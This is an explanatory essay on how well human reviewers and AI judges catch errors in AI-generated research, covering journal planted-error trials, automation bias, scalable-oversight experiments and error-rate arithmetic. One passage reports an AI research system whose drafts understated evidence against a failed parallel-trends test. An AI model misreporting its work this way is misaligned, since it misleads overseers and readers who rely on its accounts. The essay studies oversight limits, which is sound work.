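FARS, another automated research system, wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a tool that helps people decide which of FARS's first 103 papers to examine closely. The tool shows each paper's topic, its novelty compared with the others, and its score from an automated reviewer, along with the most common criticisms.

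About three quarters of the papers scored between 5 and 6, so the score alone does little to separate them. The low-scoring ones more often had weak comparisons with existing methods, missing related work, and too little statistical testing, all faults that a reader can find in the paper itself. A paper based on an undisclosed change of dataset might still score well, and nobody would then select it for closer review. Pal and Mueller present the tool as a way to set priorities and did not measure whether the papers it highlights contain more errors than the rest.

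Software that reads logs can flag more of the hidden problems, but it also raises false alarms. In the preprint version of the audit test, the AI auditor with logs and code caught 78.3% of flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30.0% of clean ones. At those rates, if 20 of 100 projects were flawed, it would flag about 16 flawed projects and 24 clean ones. Reviewers who read only the flagged projects would read about 40 instead of 100 and miss about four flawed ones.

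Reviewing everything is safest where the volume allows it, and anything less is hard to justify when a mistake could harm patients. Otherwise, a laboratory can review all the flagged items plus a random sample of the rest. Suppose it has 200 analyses, its software flags 30, and its reviewers have time for 50. They can read the 30 flagged analyses and 20 chosen at random from the other 170. If 4 of those 20 are wrong, about 34 of the 170 probably are, and the laboratory should hold all 170 back until it knows why the software missed the errors.

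Reviewers shouldn't know which items the software flagged. Otherwise they may check the flagged items more closely and skim the rest, which would make the random sample look better than it is.

### One analysis in a good and a poor review stage

In one run, HLER proposed to study whether a Chinese rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation, as measured in blood samples from a national survey. It would compare rural residents, who were eligible for the scheme, with urban residents before and after the scheme's introduction around 2006. This method works only if inflammation in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the scheme. If the trends were already diverging, a difference after 2006 doesn't show that the scheme caused it.

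In a poor review stage, the reviewer would receive only the finished paper and a form with boxes for "accept" and "reject". HLER's early drafts understated the evidence against parallel trends and treated estimates from restricted samples as a possible fix. A reviewer would learn from such a draft that the analysis had raised a concern and apparently dealt with it, but without the log couldn't tell how many restricted samples the system had tried. The reviewer might well accept the paper, and a causal claim would be published with a person's name on it.

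HLER's own review stage worked better. The question passed the first gate because it was plausible and the blood measurement was objective. Fixed code then tested the trends and found a large difference between the groups before the scheme began (t = −4, p < 0.001). The model could play down this result in the text, but it couldn't leave out the test or change the calculation. Over several rounds of AI criticism, the problem went from a reported concern to a reason not to publish. At the last gate, the person refused to approve the paper.

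Even this stage could have been better, because the failed test was available when the method was under review and the work still continued to a full draft. A written condition could have stopped it earlier, such as requiring the reviewer to record a reason before any analysis continues after a failed trend test. The outcome would then have depended less on one person resisting a well-written paper at the end.

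### What the signature means

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added a section on AI in January 2026. *V. Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* makes people ultimately responsible for reviewing AI-assisted content and making sure it is accurate. According to *A. Use of AI by Authors*, authors should carefully review and edit AI output, and describe how they used AI in both the cover letter and the paper. They should not list a chatbot as an author, because it can't take responsibility for the work.

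ICMJE's *A. Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions for authorship, and an author must meet all of them:

- a substantial contribution to the idea or design, or to obtaining, analysing or interpreting the data
- drafting the paper or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content
- final approval of the published version
- agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

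A person who only approves a finished AI paper would have trouble meeting the first condition. The AI can't be an author either, so a fully automated paper may have nobody who qualifies. A person who chose the question and approved the method at earlier gates has a much better claim to authorship.

The same update (ICMJE, 2026) also recommends that all authors be able to review the data behind the results, and allows editors to ask which authors had access to the data and took part in the analysis. Editors should probably always ask this when an AI wrote the analysis.

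arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before peer review, has a similar rule about responsibility and now enforces it with a penalty. Research Information quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, as saying that "each author takes full responsibility for all its contents", however the authors produced them. Authors who submit clear evidence of unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension, as CERN Courier (2026) reports in *arXiv's one-strike rule on AI*. Examples include citations of papers that don't exist and a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Co-authors normally share responsibility, but arXiv would not suspend every member of a collaboration of thousands.

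The Next Web points out that the penalty targets papers whose own text proves that nobody checked them. A fluent paper with real references and an undisclosed change of dataset contains no such proof, so its authors would be unlikely to face it.

Authors sign the same statement whether they repeated every analysis or read only the abstract. A signature shows who must answer for a paper, but not which files the signer opened, how long they spent on them, or whether they had the expertise to find a mistake.

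A laboratory can ask signers for a more specific record that lists the analyses they repeated, the numbers they compared with the output, the runs in the log they examined, and what they did not check. Later readers would then know where an error is most likely to remain. But the record would measure the reviewers' effort rather than their accuracy, since a reviewer can open every file and still miss an error.

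## How human reviewers miss errors and defer to the machine

To measure how many errors reviewers miss, researchers need to know how many there were to find, so they insert planted errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Medical journals ran several trials of this kind long before AI could write a paper. These trials are a useful starting point because the reviewers were experts and had no machine to defer to.

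### How many planted errors journal reviewers found

In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers for an emergency medicine journal an invented report of a drug trial containing ten major errors. The same year, Godlee and two colleagues published a trial in which they added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a trial in which 607 reviewers for the BMJ received three papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones.

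| Trial | Reviewers who replied | Planted in each paper | Found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major errors | About a third |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 weaknesses | 2, or 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 for each paper | 9 major errors | 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 on the three papers, or 29% to 33% |

Reviewers varied widely in how many errors they found. On the first BMJ paper, the standard deviation was 1.9 errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, so a reviewer one standard deviation below the average found fewer than one error and a reviewer one above it found four or five. No reviewer in Godlee's trial commented on more than five of the eight weaknesses, according to an abstract in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts*. In Baxt's trial, 68% of reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

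These reviewers were better at rejecting bad papers than at finding everything wrong with them. Of the 199 reviewers in Baxt's trial who made a recommendation, 117 wanted the paper rejected, 67 wanted it revised and 15 wanted it accepted. In the BMJ trial, 76% of reviewers without special training recommended rejection. A reviewer who has found two fatal problems has little reason to look for a third, so the detection rates probably understate what some reviewers could have found.

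A paper with nine or ten major errors gives a reviewer many chances to find one, but an AI-written paper may have only one serious error, such as an undisclosed change of dataset. If a reviewer catches that kind of error 30% of the time, they will miss it 70% of the time.

Reviewers' chance of catching an error also depends on what kind it is. BMJ reviewers most often found biased randomisation, meaning that the trial had not assigned patients to treatments fairly. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed it, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context. Every test paper contained planted errors, so we can't tell from these trials how often the same reviewers would have rejected a sound paper.

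### When two committees review the same paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews the papers. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two separate committees judge about 10% of the submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) revisits the results. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version from 2021, in which the reviewers didn't know that a second committee had the same paper.

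| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they made different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same figure if committees had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

About half of the list of accepted papers would therefore have changed if the conference had run its review again. The committees agreed more often on what to reject, but this is partly because they rejected most papers. Discussion hardly increased their agreement, with the correlation between the two committees' average scores rising from 0.575 when the authors first saw the reviews to 0.586 afterward. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

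Greater selectivity made the decisions more arbitrary. If the conference had accepted only the papers its committees chose for special presentations, one committee would have accepted 29 papers and the other 25, with only three in common.

Most of the 203 disagreements seem to have been about merit, so the 50.6% should not be read as a rate of missed errors. NeurIPS committees judge novelty and importance as well as correctness, and many papers were borderline. Disagreement fell from 23.0% to 16.0% when Beygelzimer and colleagues treated as consistent any decision that the committees had marked as borderline. The conference also accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. It rejected only four papers for this reason after one committee had accepted them, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

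The four papers matter more here because, in each case, one committee approved a paper with a flaw serious enough to reject it. This happened even though most committees had at least three reviewers. The committees also disagreed about which papers needed an ethics review. One flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were flagged by both.

### What changes when a machine wrote the work

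Reviewers of AI-written work have the same limits, plus some new ones. The best known is automation bias, or deferring too readily to a machine. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms (breast X-rays) alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

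| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

Good writing adds to the problem. Clear prose from a human author is at least weak evidence of careful work, because the same person usually did the analysis and the writing, but a language model can write clearly about an analysis it got wrong. In the reading experiments by Wen and colleagues, people approved more of a model's wrong answers after training had made its arguments more consistent and plausible. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a 2023 study in which a language model's explanations made physicians more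 likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

Fatigue can also make reviewers miss errors. Elizabeth Krupinski and colleagues (2010) had 40 radiologists look for fractures in X-rays before and after a day's work. Their accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, fell from 0.885 to 0.852. This means that, given one X-ray with a fracture and one without, they would have rated the one with the fracture as more suspicious 88.5% of the time before work and 85.2% of the time after. The fall was modest, but the radiologists were doing a familiar job, and someone who has to read thousands of lines of logs may do worse. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, report that people who feel overloaded tend either to accept whatever the system recommends or to stop using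 it, and that nobody yet knows why some do one and some the other.

Errors also become harder to find as they become rarer. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with volunteers who searched cluttered images for tools:

| Share of images that contained a tool | Share of tools that volunteers missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

The tools in the last row were no harder to see. People who rarely find anything seem to give up sooner and need more evidence before they report something. The effect also occurs outside the laboratory, among experts. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added a set of mammograms to the normal workload of a screening service, where cancer is rare, and expert readers missed 30% of the cancers in the set. When half of the mammograms in a session showed cancer, expert readers missed 12% of the same cancers.

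If this carries over to written work, reviewers will catch a smaller share of a model's errors as the model improves and its errors become rarer. Ordinary reviewers would then catch a smaller share of errors than the journal trials suggest, since every test paper in those trials was full of errors. But searching an image is quite different from following an argument, so the size of the effect could well be different.

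### An experiment with 20 minutes of research per question

The mammogram readers had to decide quickly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether reviewers do better with more time and access to other sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation from Lojban, an invented language. The researchers altered the questions so that nobody could find them online word for word, and experts verified the correct answers.

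Each question went through four steps:

1. The participant gave an initial probability for each answer.
2. The participant read an answer by GPT-4, a model from 2023, knowing that it was correct most of the time but not always. Half of the participants also received six questions, written by the same model, to guide their research.
3. The participant revised the probabilities.
4. The participant researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and then gave final probabilities.

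GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, participants without the guiding questions were right on 74% and those with them on 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant. At 20 minutes per question, each person spent about 16 hours on research, or roughly 1,700 hours for the whole group. On average, they were slightly less accurate than someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer without checking it.

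Some arithmetic shows why it is so hard to beat the model. Let a be the model's accuracy, d the share of its wrong answers that a reviewer overturns, and f the share of its right answers that the reviewer overturns by mistake. With two possible answers, overturning one means choosing the other, so

accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d.

The final accuracy is higher than the model's own accuracy, a, only if d/f is greater than a/(1 − a), where d is the share of wrong answers that reviewers overturn and f is the share of right answers they overturn. With a = 0.75, reviewers must be more than three times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. If they overturn 10% of the right answers, they need to overturn more than 30% of the wrong ones. If they overturned only 26% of the wrong ones, the final accuracy would be 74%. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the ratio has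 to exceed 19.

The participants' confidence is more worrying than their accuracy. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they first read it and again after they researched it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to seek and favour evidence for what they already believe. Many participants said they looked for something that contradicted the AI, didn't find it, and took that as support. One explained that "more often than not, AI is correct".

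That participant had a point, since GPT-4 was correct three times out of four. Failing to find a contradiction is also some evidence that an answer is right. But someone who weighed the evidence well would, on average, become less confident in wrong answers as they learned more. The research helped somewhat, because participants moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than towards its right ones, but they still moved towards the wrong ones.

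Another possible explanation is that the model and the participants made the same mistakes for the same reason. GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, and the online sources on those questions may be misleading or hard for a layperson to follow. The experiment had no group that did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer, so its results don't distinguish this explanation from confirmation bias. Both problems would have much the same practical effect on a laboratory that relies on the reviewers, but they need different remedies. Hiding the AI's answer would reduce confirmation bias, whereas misleading sources call for a reviewer who knows the subject.

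The guiding questions may have failed because they weren't very good. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its guiding questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer, rising to 55% for those it had marked as high priority. In the first of two waves of participants, the group with guiding questions did significantly worse than the group without them (72% against 74%). Participants may have followed the list instead of thinking about the answer.

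### Reanalysing a more encouraging experiment

An earlier experiment had suggested that even a simple conversation with a model could help people judge its answers. In Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues asked people to answer hard questions while chatting with an unreliable model. (Scalable oversight means methods that let a weaker judge reliably evaluate a more capable model.) The questions came from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge in many subjects, and QuALITY, which asks about long stories that participants didn't have time to read in full. The participants did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did without it.

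When Recchia and colleagues re-examined the transcripts, they found that participants sent an average of 4.52 messages on MMLU questions they got right and 5.60 on those they got wrong. Participants did best when they sent no messages, and each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. These results would fit a simple strategy in which people answer the questions they know and accept the model's answer to the rest. They don't suggest that people caught errors by cross-examining the model.

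That strategy can score higher than the person or the model alone, even if no one checks any answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 60, getting about 55 right in total. Suppose the model gets 65% right on both groups. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the other 60, they get 40 + 39 = 79 right, but they catch none of the model's 21 errors on the questions they copied.

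A reviewer who works like this adds something only where they already know the answer, which by definition they don't for new scientific results.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that participants used this strategy. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, and people might have done even worse on those questions without the conversation. The reanalysis also doesn't undermine the QuALITY result, because nobody could know the answers in advance on that task and the number of messages had no significant relation to accuracy. Recchia and colleagues think the simple strategy wouldn't have helped on that task, so something else must explain the gain. Being able to look things up in the story may have helped, and having the data and code should help a reviewer in the same way.

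They also ran their own smaller experiment, in which 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5, an older model, about difficult questions with two possible answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often. Another group also read the model's arguments for both answers and was right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone. Reading both sides may have restored some of the lost accuracy, but it didn't make people more accurate than the model they were supposed to check.

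### Physicians who receive AI advice

The participants in these experiments were mostly laypeople. Several teams have run randomised trials of how AI advice affects physicians, who have relevant training. Bokov and colleagues review the main trials.

The clearest test of wrong advice is by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023). They gave 457 hospital clinicians short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with a chest X-ray, and asked for the likely causes. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. These were the effects of adding AI advice:

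| AI advice | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model, with explanations | +4.4 |
| Systematically biased model | −11.3 |
| Systematically biased model, with explanations | −9.1 |

Bad advice hurt the clinicians' performance far more than good advice helped it. The clinicians were also shown images meant to explain what had influenced the model, which should have given them a chance to spot the bias. These explanations recovered only about two points of the loss, and that difference was not statistically significant.

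In a trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024), fifty physicians worked through diagnostic cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, so those given access to it had good advice available and often failed to benefit from it. It would be hard to call this automation bias. Some of them may have kept to their first diagnosis and discounted output that contradicted it, which would be confirmation bias.

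Goh and colleagues found a larger benefit in a second trial (2025), on treatment decisions. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. Again, they did not outperform GPT-4 alone. Bokov and colleagues describe a third trial, from 2026, in which physicians with AI did better than physicians without it, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

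For a patient, the important comparison is with unaided physicians, and it favours using AI. To judge human review, we have to compare the AI's output before and after review, and the physicians in these trials improved it little or not at all on average. Review could still be useful despite that average, because a physician who makes the typical answer slightly worse might also stop a rare and dangerous one.

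### What 106 studies of people working with AI found

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments, published from 2020 to 2023, that measured how people and AI performed alone and together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Recchia and colleagues' summary says this result depended on two factors.

One factor was the type of task. Human-AI combinations tended to lose performance when people had to make decisions and to gain it when they had to create something. Accepting or rejecting an output is a decision, so human review is the kind of task where performance tended to drop.

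The other factor was whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, but when the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. This makes sense if people can't reliably tell when the AI is wrong. Someone who knows more than the AI can take its good suggestions and recognise its bad ones, but someone who knows less will overrule it when it is right.

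These averages may not apply to current practice. The overall loss disappeared when only studies from 2022 and 2023 were counted, and many of the earlier experiments used simple classifiers that couldn't explain their outputs or answer questions. But models have improved a great deal since 2023, and AI now outperforms people on many more tasks. Combinations did badly when the AI was better than the person.

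### Experts on their own ground

Some researchers have found little or no automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed 37 studies of AI assistance with data analysis and decisions, and found conflicting results on whether experts in a subject defer to the machine, even when the systems worked in much the same way. They suggest the results conflict partly because researchers test very different tasks and often don't report how much their participants knew about the subject, data analysis or AI.

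People may defer less when they can judge the evidence themselves. Ziadeh and Knoche report that experts in a subject rely less on a system's explanation of a particular recommendation, because they can often decide from the raw data. A physician looking at a patient's records, for example, may have a treatment in mind before reading what the AI suggests. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. In Hwang and colleagues' study of research reports, experts likewise gave in to an AI judge less often on questions they had written themselves.

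This supports giving each analysis to someone who works on that kind of data, even if that reviewer is less eminent or harder to find. But it helps less with AI-produced science than one might expect. A single Kosmos run may combine several fields, so no reviewer knows all of the material well. In the journal trials, even reviewers who saw papers from their own field missed about two thirds of the major errors.

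Experts can also trust a system too much because they helped to direct it. Ziadeh and Knoche call this customisation bias, in which people who adjust a system's settings may come to see its output as a reflection of their own knowledge. A scientist who chose the question and approved the method at an early gate might therefore judge the result too generously. It may be better for someone else to review the final analysis, with the first scientist available to explain those choices.

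### Remedies and how well they worked

Journals have put the most effort into training reviewers, with disappointing results. In the BMJ trial, some reviewers attended a workshop and others studied a package on their own. Both groups became more likely to recommend rejecting a flawed paper (92% and 84%, compared with 76% without training). The trial included no sound papers, however, so they may simply have become harsher. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers* covers ten randomised trials, only one of which measured how many errors reviewers found. In that trial, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors, compared with 2.7 for untrained reviewers, so even with training they missed almost two thirds.

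Training did even less for the overall quality of reviews. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which combined four trials with 616 reviewers, found no effect, although the estimate was imprecise. *Effect of attendance at a training session on peer reviewer quality* (1998) found that a four-hour workshop didn't improve reviewers' performance either. Cochrane also reports that emails reminding reviewers to use reporting checklists made little or no difference to how complete the published papers were.

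More specific help seems to work better. In Chauvin (2019), early-career researchers received training and a tool for checking whether clinical trial reports contained the required information. They detected inadequate reporting more often than the journals' usual reviewers. The tool probably helped because the task was much narrower than judging a whole paper. A laboratory could do the same for AI-written analyses by assigning one person only to check that the number of rows in the data matches the number in the paper. This would not help with errors that nobody had been assigned to check for.

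Godlee and colleagues tested whether hiding authors' names from reviewers, or making reviewers sign their reports, improved error detection. Neither had a measurable effect, and every group found about two of the eight weaknesses. Reviewers who didn't know the authors' names were less likely to recommend rejection, though they found no fewer weaknesses. Journals that hope to improve the checking of AI-written papers by making a named person responsible may see other benefits from accountability, but in this trial signing reports did not help reviewers find more errors.

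Explanations from the AI have had mixed results. In Jabbour's trial, they did little to reduce the harm from biased advice. Ziadeh and Knoche report that showing people evidence against a recommendation helped in some studies but only added to their workload in others. Model cards are short documents that describe a model's training data, known biases and intended use. They reduced automation bias in one study, but similar information had no effect in others.

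The 2026 physician trial gives some support to having reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. It compared physicians who received the AI's opinion at the start with others who used it as a second opinion, and both groups did better than physicians without AI. Asking for the human's view first therefore doesn't appear to lose the benefit of the AI, but the trial, as Bokov and colleagues summarise it, doesn't establish that this order catches more of the AI's errors.

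Another approach is to choose better reviewers, but credentials are a poor guide. *Peer Review* cites a 2007 study in which no identifiable type of formal training or experience predicted how well reviewers performed. The *1997 Abstracts* report that reviewers trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, but only by a quarter of a standard deviation. Past performance is a better guide. Among 124 reviewers of an invented manuscript, the ratings editors had given their reviews had a correlation of 0.53 with the number of flaws they reported. Highly rated reviewers reported about twice as many flaws as the others.

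Planted errors could also help with selection, and they may counter the effect of rarity. Airports regularly show security staff false images of weapons among the real luggage, partly to keep them alert. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of searching in which targets were common, with feedback after each decision, reduced misses when targets became rare again. A laboratory could similarly mix analyses containing known errors into its reviewers' ordinary work and tell them afterwards what they missed. The planted errors must resemble those the AI system makes, or reviewers will learn to look for the wrong mistakes. The laboratory also has to remove every planted error before it releases the work.

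## Calculating how much error gets through

A detection rate becomes useful once we combine it with the number of errors there were to catch. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong before review, s the reviewer's detection rate, and f the reviewer's false rejection rate. A share p(1 − s) of all outputs is wrong and gets accepted, and a share (1 − p)(1 − f) is correct and gets accepted. Therefore

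residual error rate = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose a model produces 1,000 analyses, of which 10% are wrong. The reviewer catches 30% of the wrong ones, roughly the share of planted errors that journal referees found, and rejects 5% of the correct ones. The reviewer therefore rejects 30 of the 100 wrong analyses and 45 of the 900 correct ones. That leaves 925 accepted analyses, of which 70 are wrong. Review has lowered the error rate from 10% to 7.6%, and 45 of the 75 analyses it removed were correct.

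### A better model or a better reviewer

The table changes one number at a time and keeps f at 5%:

| | Wrong before review | Detection rate | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 30% | 925 | 70 | 7.6% |
| Better reviewer | 10% | 80% | 875 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Better model | 2% | 30% | 945 | 14 | 1.5% |
| Both | 2% | 80% | 935 | 4 | 0.4% |

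The better model gives a lower error rate than the better reviewer. Review contributes very little to that result, lowering the better model's error rate by only half a percentage point, from 2.0% to 1.5%.

Odds make it easier to separate the two contributions:

odds of an error after review = odds of an error before review × (1 − s)/(1 − f).

The reviewer who catches 30% of errors multiplies the odds of error by 0.70/0.95, or 0.74, whatever the model, and the reviewer who catches 80% multiplies them by 0.21. If a reviewer rejects flawed and sound outputs at the same rate (s = f), the factor is 1 and review does not change the error rate, however many outputs are rejected.

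A laboratory that sees only the 1.5% error rate could easily credit its reviewers for it. If it then used the same model and reviewers on a harder problem, where 30% of the analyses were wrong, 24% of the accepted analyses would be wrong, even though the reviewers were no worse than before.

The calculation also assumes that s stays the same as the model improves. If reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare, as people do when they search images for rare targets, s might fall from 30% to 15%. The better model's residual error rate would then be 1.8%, and review would have done very little to reduce it.

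### Estimating the detection rate with planted errors

A laboratory can estimate s by planting errors in the work under review. If reviewers catch 15 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 44%. Including analyses known to be correct allows the laboratory to estimate f in the same way. If the planted errors are easier to catch than the model's own, the estimate of s will be too high. For example, if reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors but only 30% of the model's own, the laboratory in the first example would calculate a residual error rate of 4.5% when the true rate is 7.6%.

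The laboratory also needs p. It can work backwards from R, the share of outputs that the reviewers reject. Since R = ps + (1 − p)f,

p = (R − f)/(s − f).

In the first example, R is 7.5%, and the formula gives (7.5 − 5)/(30 − 5) = 10%, as it should. But a weak reviewer makes s − f small, and dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the inputs. If we know only that s is between 19% and 44%, p could be anywhere from 6% to 18%, and the residual error rate from about 4% to 16%.

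*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) studies the same correction for AI judges and works out how many human labels it needs. Applying its formula to the reviewer in our example shows that estimating p this way takes about ten times as many gold labels as checking a random sample of outputs.

In their experiments, eight models judged one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Even under ideal conditions, using the judge required fewer human labels than checking answers directly in only 6 of the 56 pairings. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as the judge would have taken four times as many labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

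Planted errors are therefore best for learning which errors reviewers miss and whether reviewers are improving. To estimate the residual error rate, a laboratory should usually get gold labels for a random sample of accepted outputs.

### What two reviewers both missed

When two people review the same material separately, the overlap between the errors they find gives a rough estimate of how many errors remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations, by marking and releasing one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.

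Suppose Ana finds 20 errors in a batch of papers, Ben finds 15, and 6 of these are the same. Ben found 6 of Ana's 20, or 30%. If he also found 30% of all the errors, then his 15 finds imply a total of 15/0.30 = 50. In general,

estimated total = (Ana's finds × Ben's finds) / finds in common.

Together they found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different errors, so both missed an estimated 21. The estimate is very uncertain because they found only six errors in common, and totals of 35 or 80 errors would also fit the data reasonably well.

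A more serious problem is that the method assumes Ben is as likely to find an error that Ana missed as one that she found. Suppose there are 100 errors, and half of them are undisclosed changes of dataset that neither reviewer can see without the logs. Among the other 50, Ana finds 40% and Ben finds 30%, independently of each other. On average they will find 20 and 15, with 6 in common, as before. The estimate is still 50, but they have missed 71 errors instead of 21, and no one could tell the difference from their reports.

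Some errors are easier to spot than others, which has a similar effect. Both reviewers tend to find the obvious ones, so their findings overlap more than they would by chance and the estimated total is too low. The estimate can also be too high. If Ana checks mainly statistics and Ben mainly citations, they will find few of the same errors, even if together they have found nearly all of them. For this method, both should look for the same kinds of errors.

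Adding reviewers doesn't remove the need for their errors to be independent. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) describes how to calculate the error rates of three or more AI systems labelling the same items without any gold labels. The method requires that, among items with the same true label and observed features, one system's mistakes are unrelated to another's. Planted errors let a laboratory partly check for independence among human reviewers, because it knows how many errors it planted and can see whether two reviewers miss the same ones more often than chance would predict.

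### How many independent reviewers a panel is worth

Let r be the average correlation between the errors of any two of n reviewers, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. If each reviewer's verdict has variance v, the average of all n has variance v[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. This is the variance we would get from averaging a smaller number of independent reviewers:

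effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine leading language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

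The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the items they agreed on, so it would have been a serious mistake to treat this panel's unanimity as near-proof.

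Human judges did better on the same material, with ten equivalent to roughly four to six independent ones. Kohli estimated this by drawing labels at random from a large pool of people. Two scientists from the same laboratory, with the same training, may well share more blind spots than two strangers from that pool. The tasks were also much simpler than reviewing research, so the figures for scientific work could be quite different.

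The effective number describes averages and votes. Many review stages instead let any one reviewer reject an output, and then we need the chance that everybody misses an error. For two reviewers with the same detection rate, it is

chance that both miss = (1 − s)² + r s(1 − s).

If each reviewer catches 30% of errors (s = 30%), two independent reviewers both miss 49% of them. If their verdicts have a correlation of 0.391, both miss 57%. In the first example, adding a second independent reviewer would lower the residual error rate from 7.6% to 5.7%. If the two reviewers' verdicts had that correlation, both among correct analyses and among wrong ones, the second review would lower the rate only to 6.5% and take the same number of working hours.

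### What a clean sample proves

If a share e of a batch is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n outputs contains no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. An error-free sample of n outputs therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the batch's error rate is below about 3/n. For n = 300, this is the 1% calculated earlier. One error in the sample would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

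This assumes that whoever checks the sample would notice every error. If they catch only a share s, each output reveals an error with probability es instead of e, and the bound becomes

e < 3/(ns).

With n = 300 and s = 30%, a clean sample shows only that the error rate is below 3.3%. To get back to 1%, the laboratory would need a clean sample of 1,000.

s is also likely to be lower for accepted outputs than for the model's output as a whole, because the errors left in accepted outputs have already got past one reviewer and tend to be harder to catch. If two reviewers each catch 30% of all errors and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.391, the second catches only 18% of the errors the first missed. The bound for 300 clean outputs is then 5.5%. If the same person checks the same outputs twice in the same way, s could be close to zero and the second check would provide almost no evidence.

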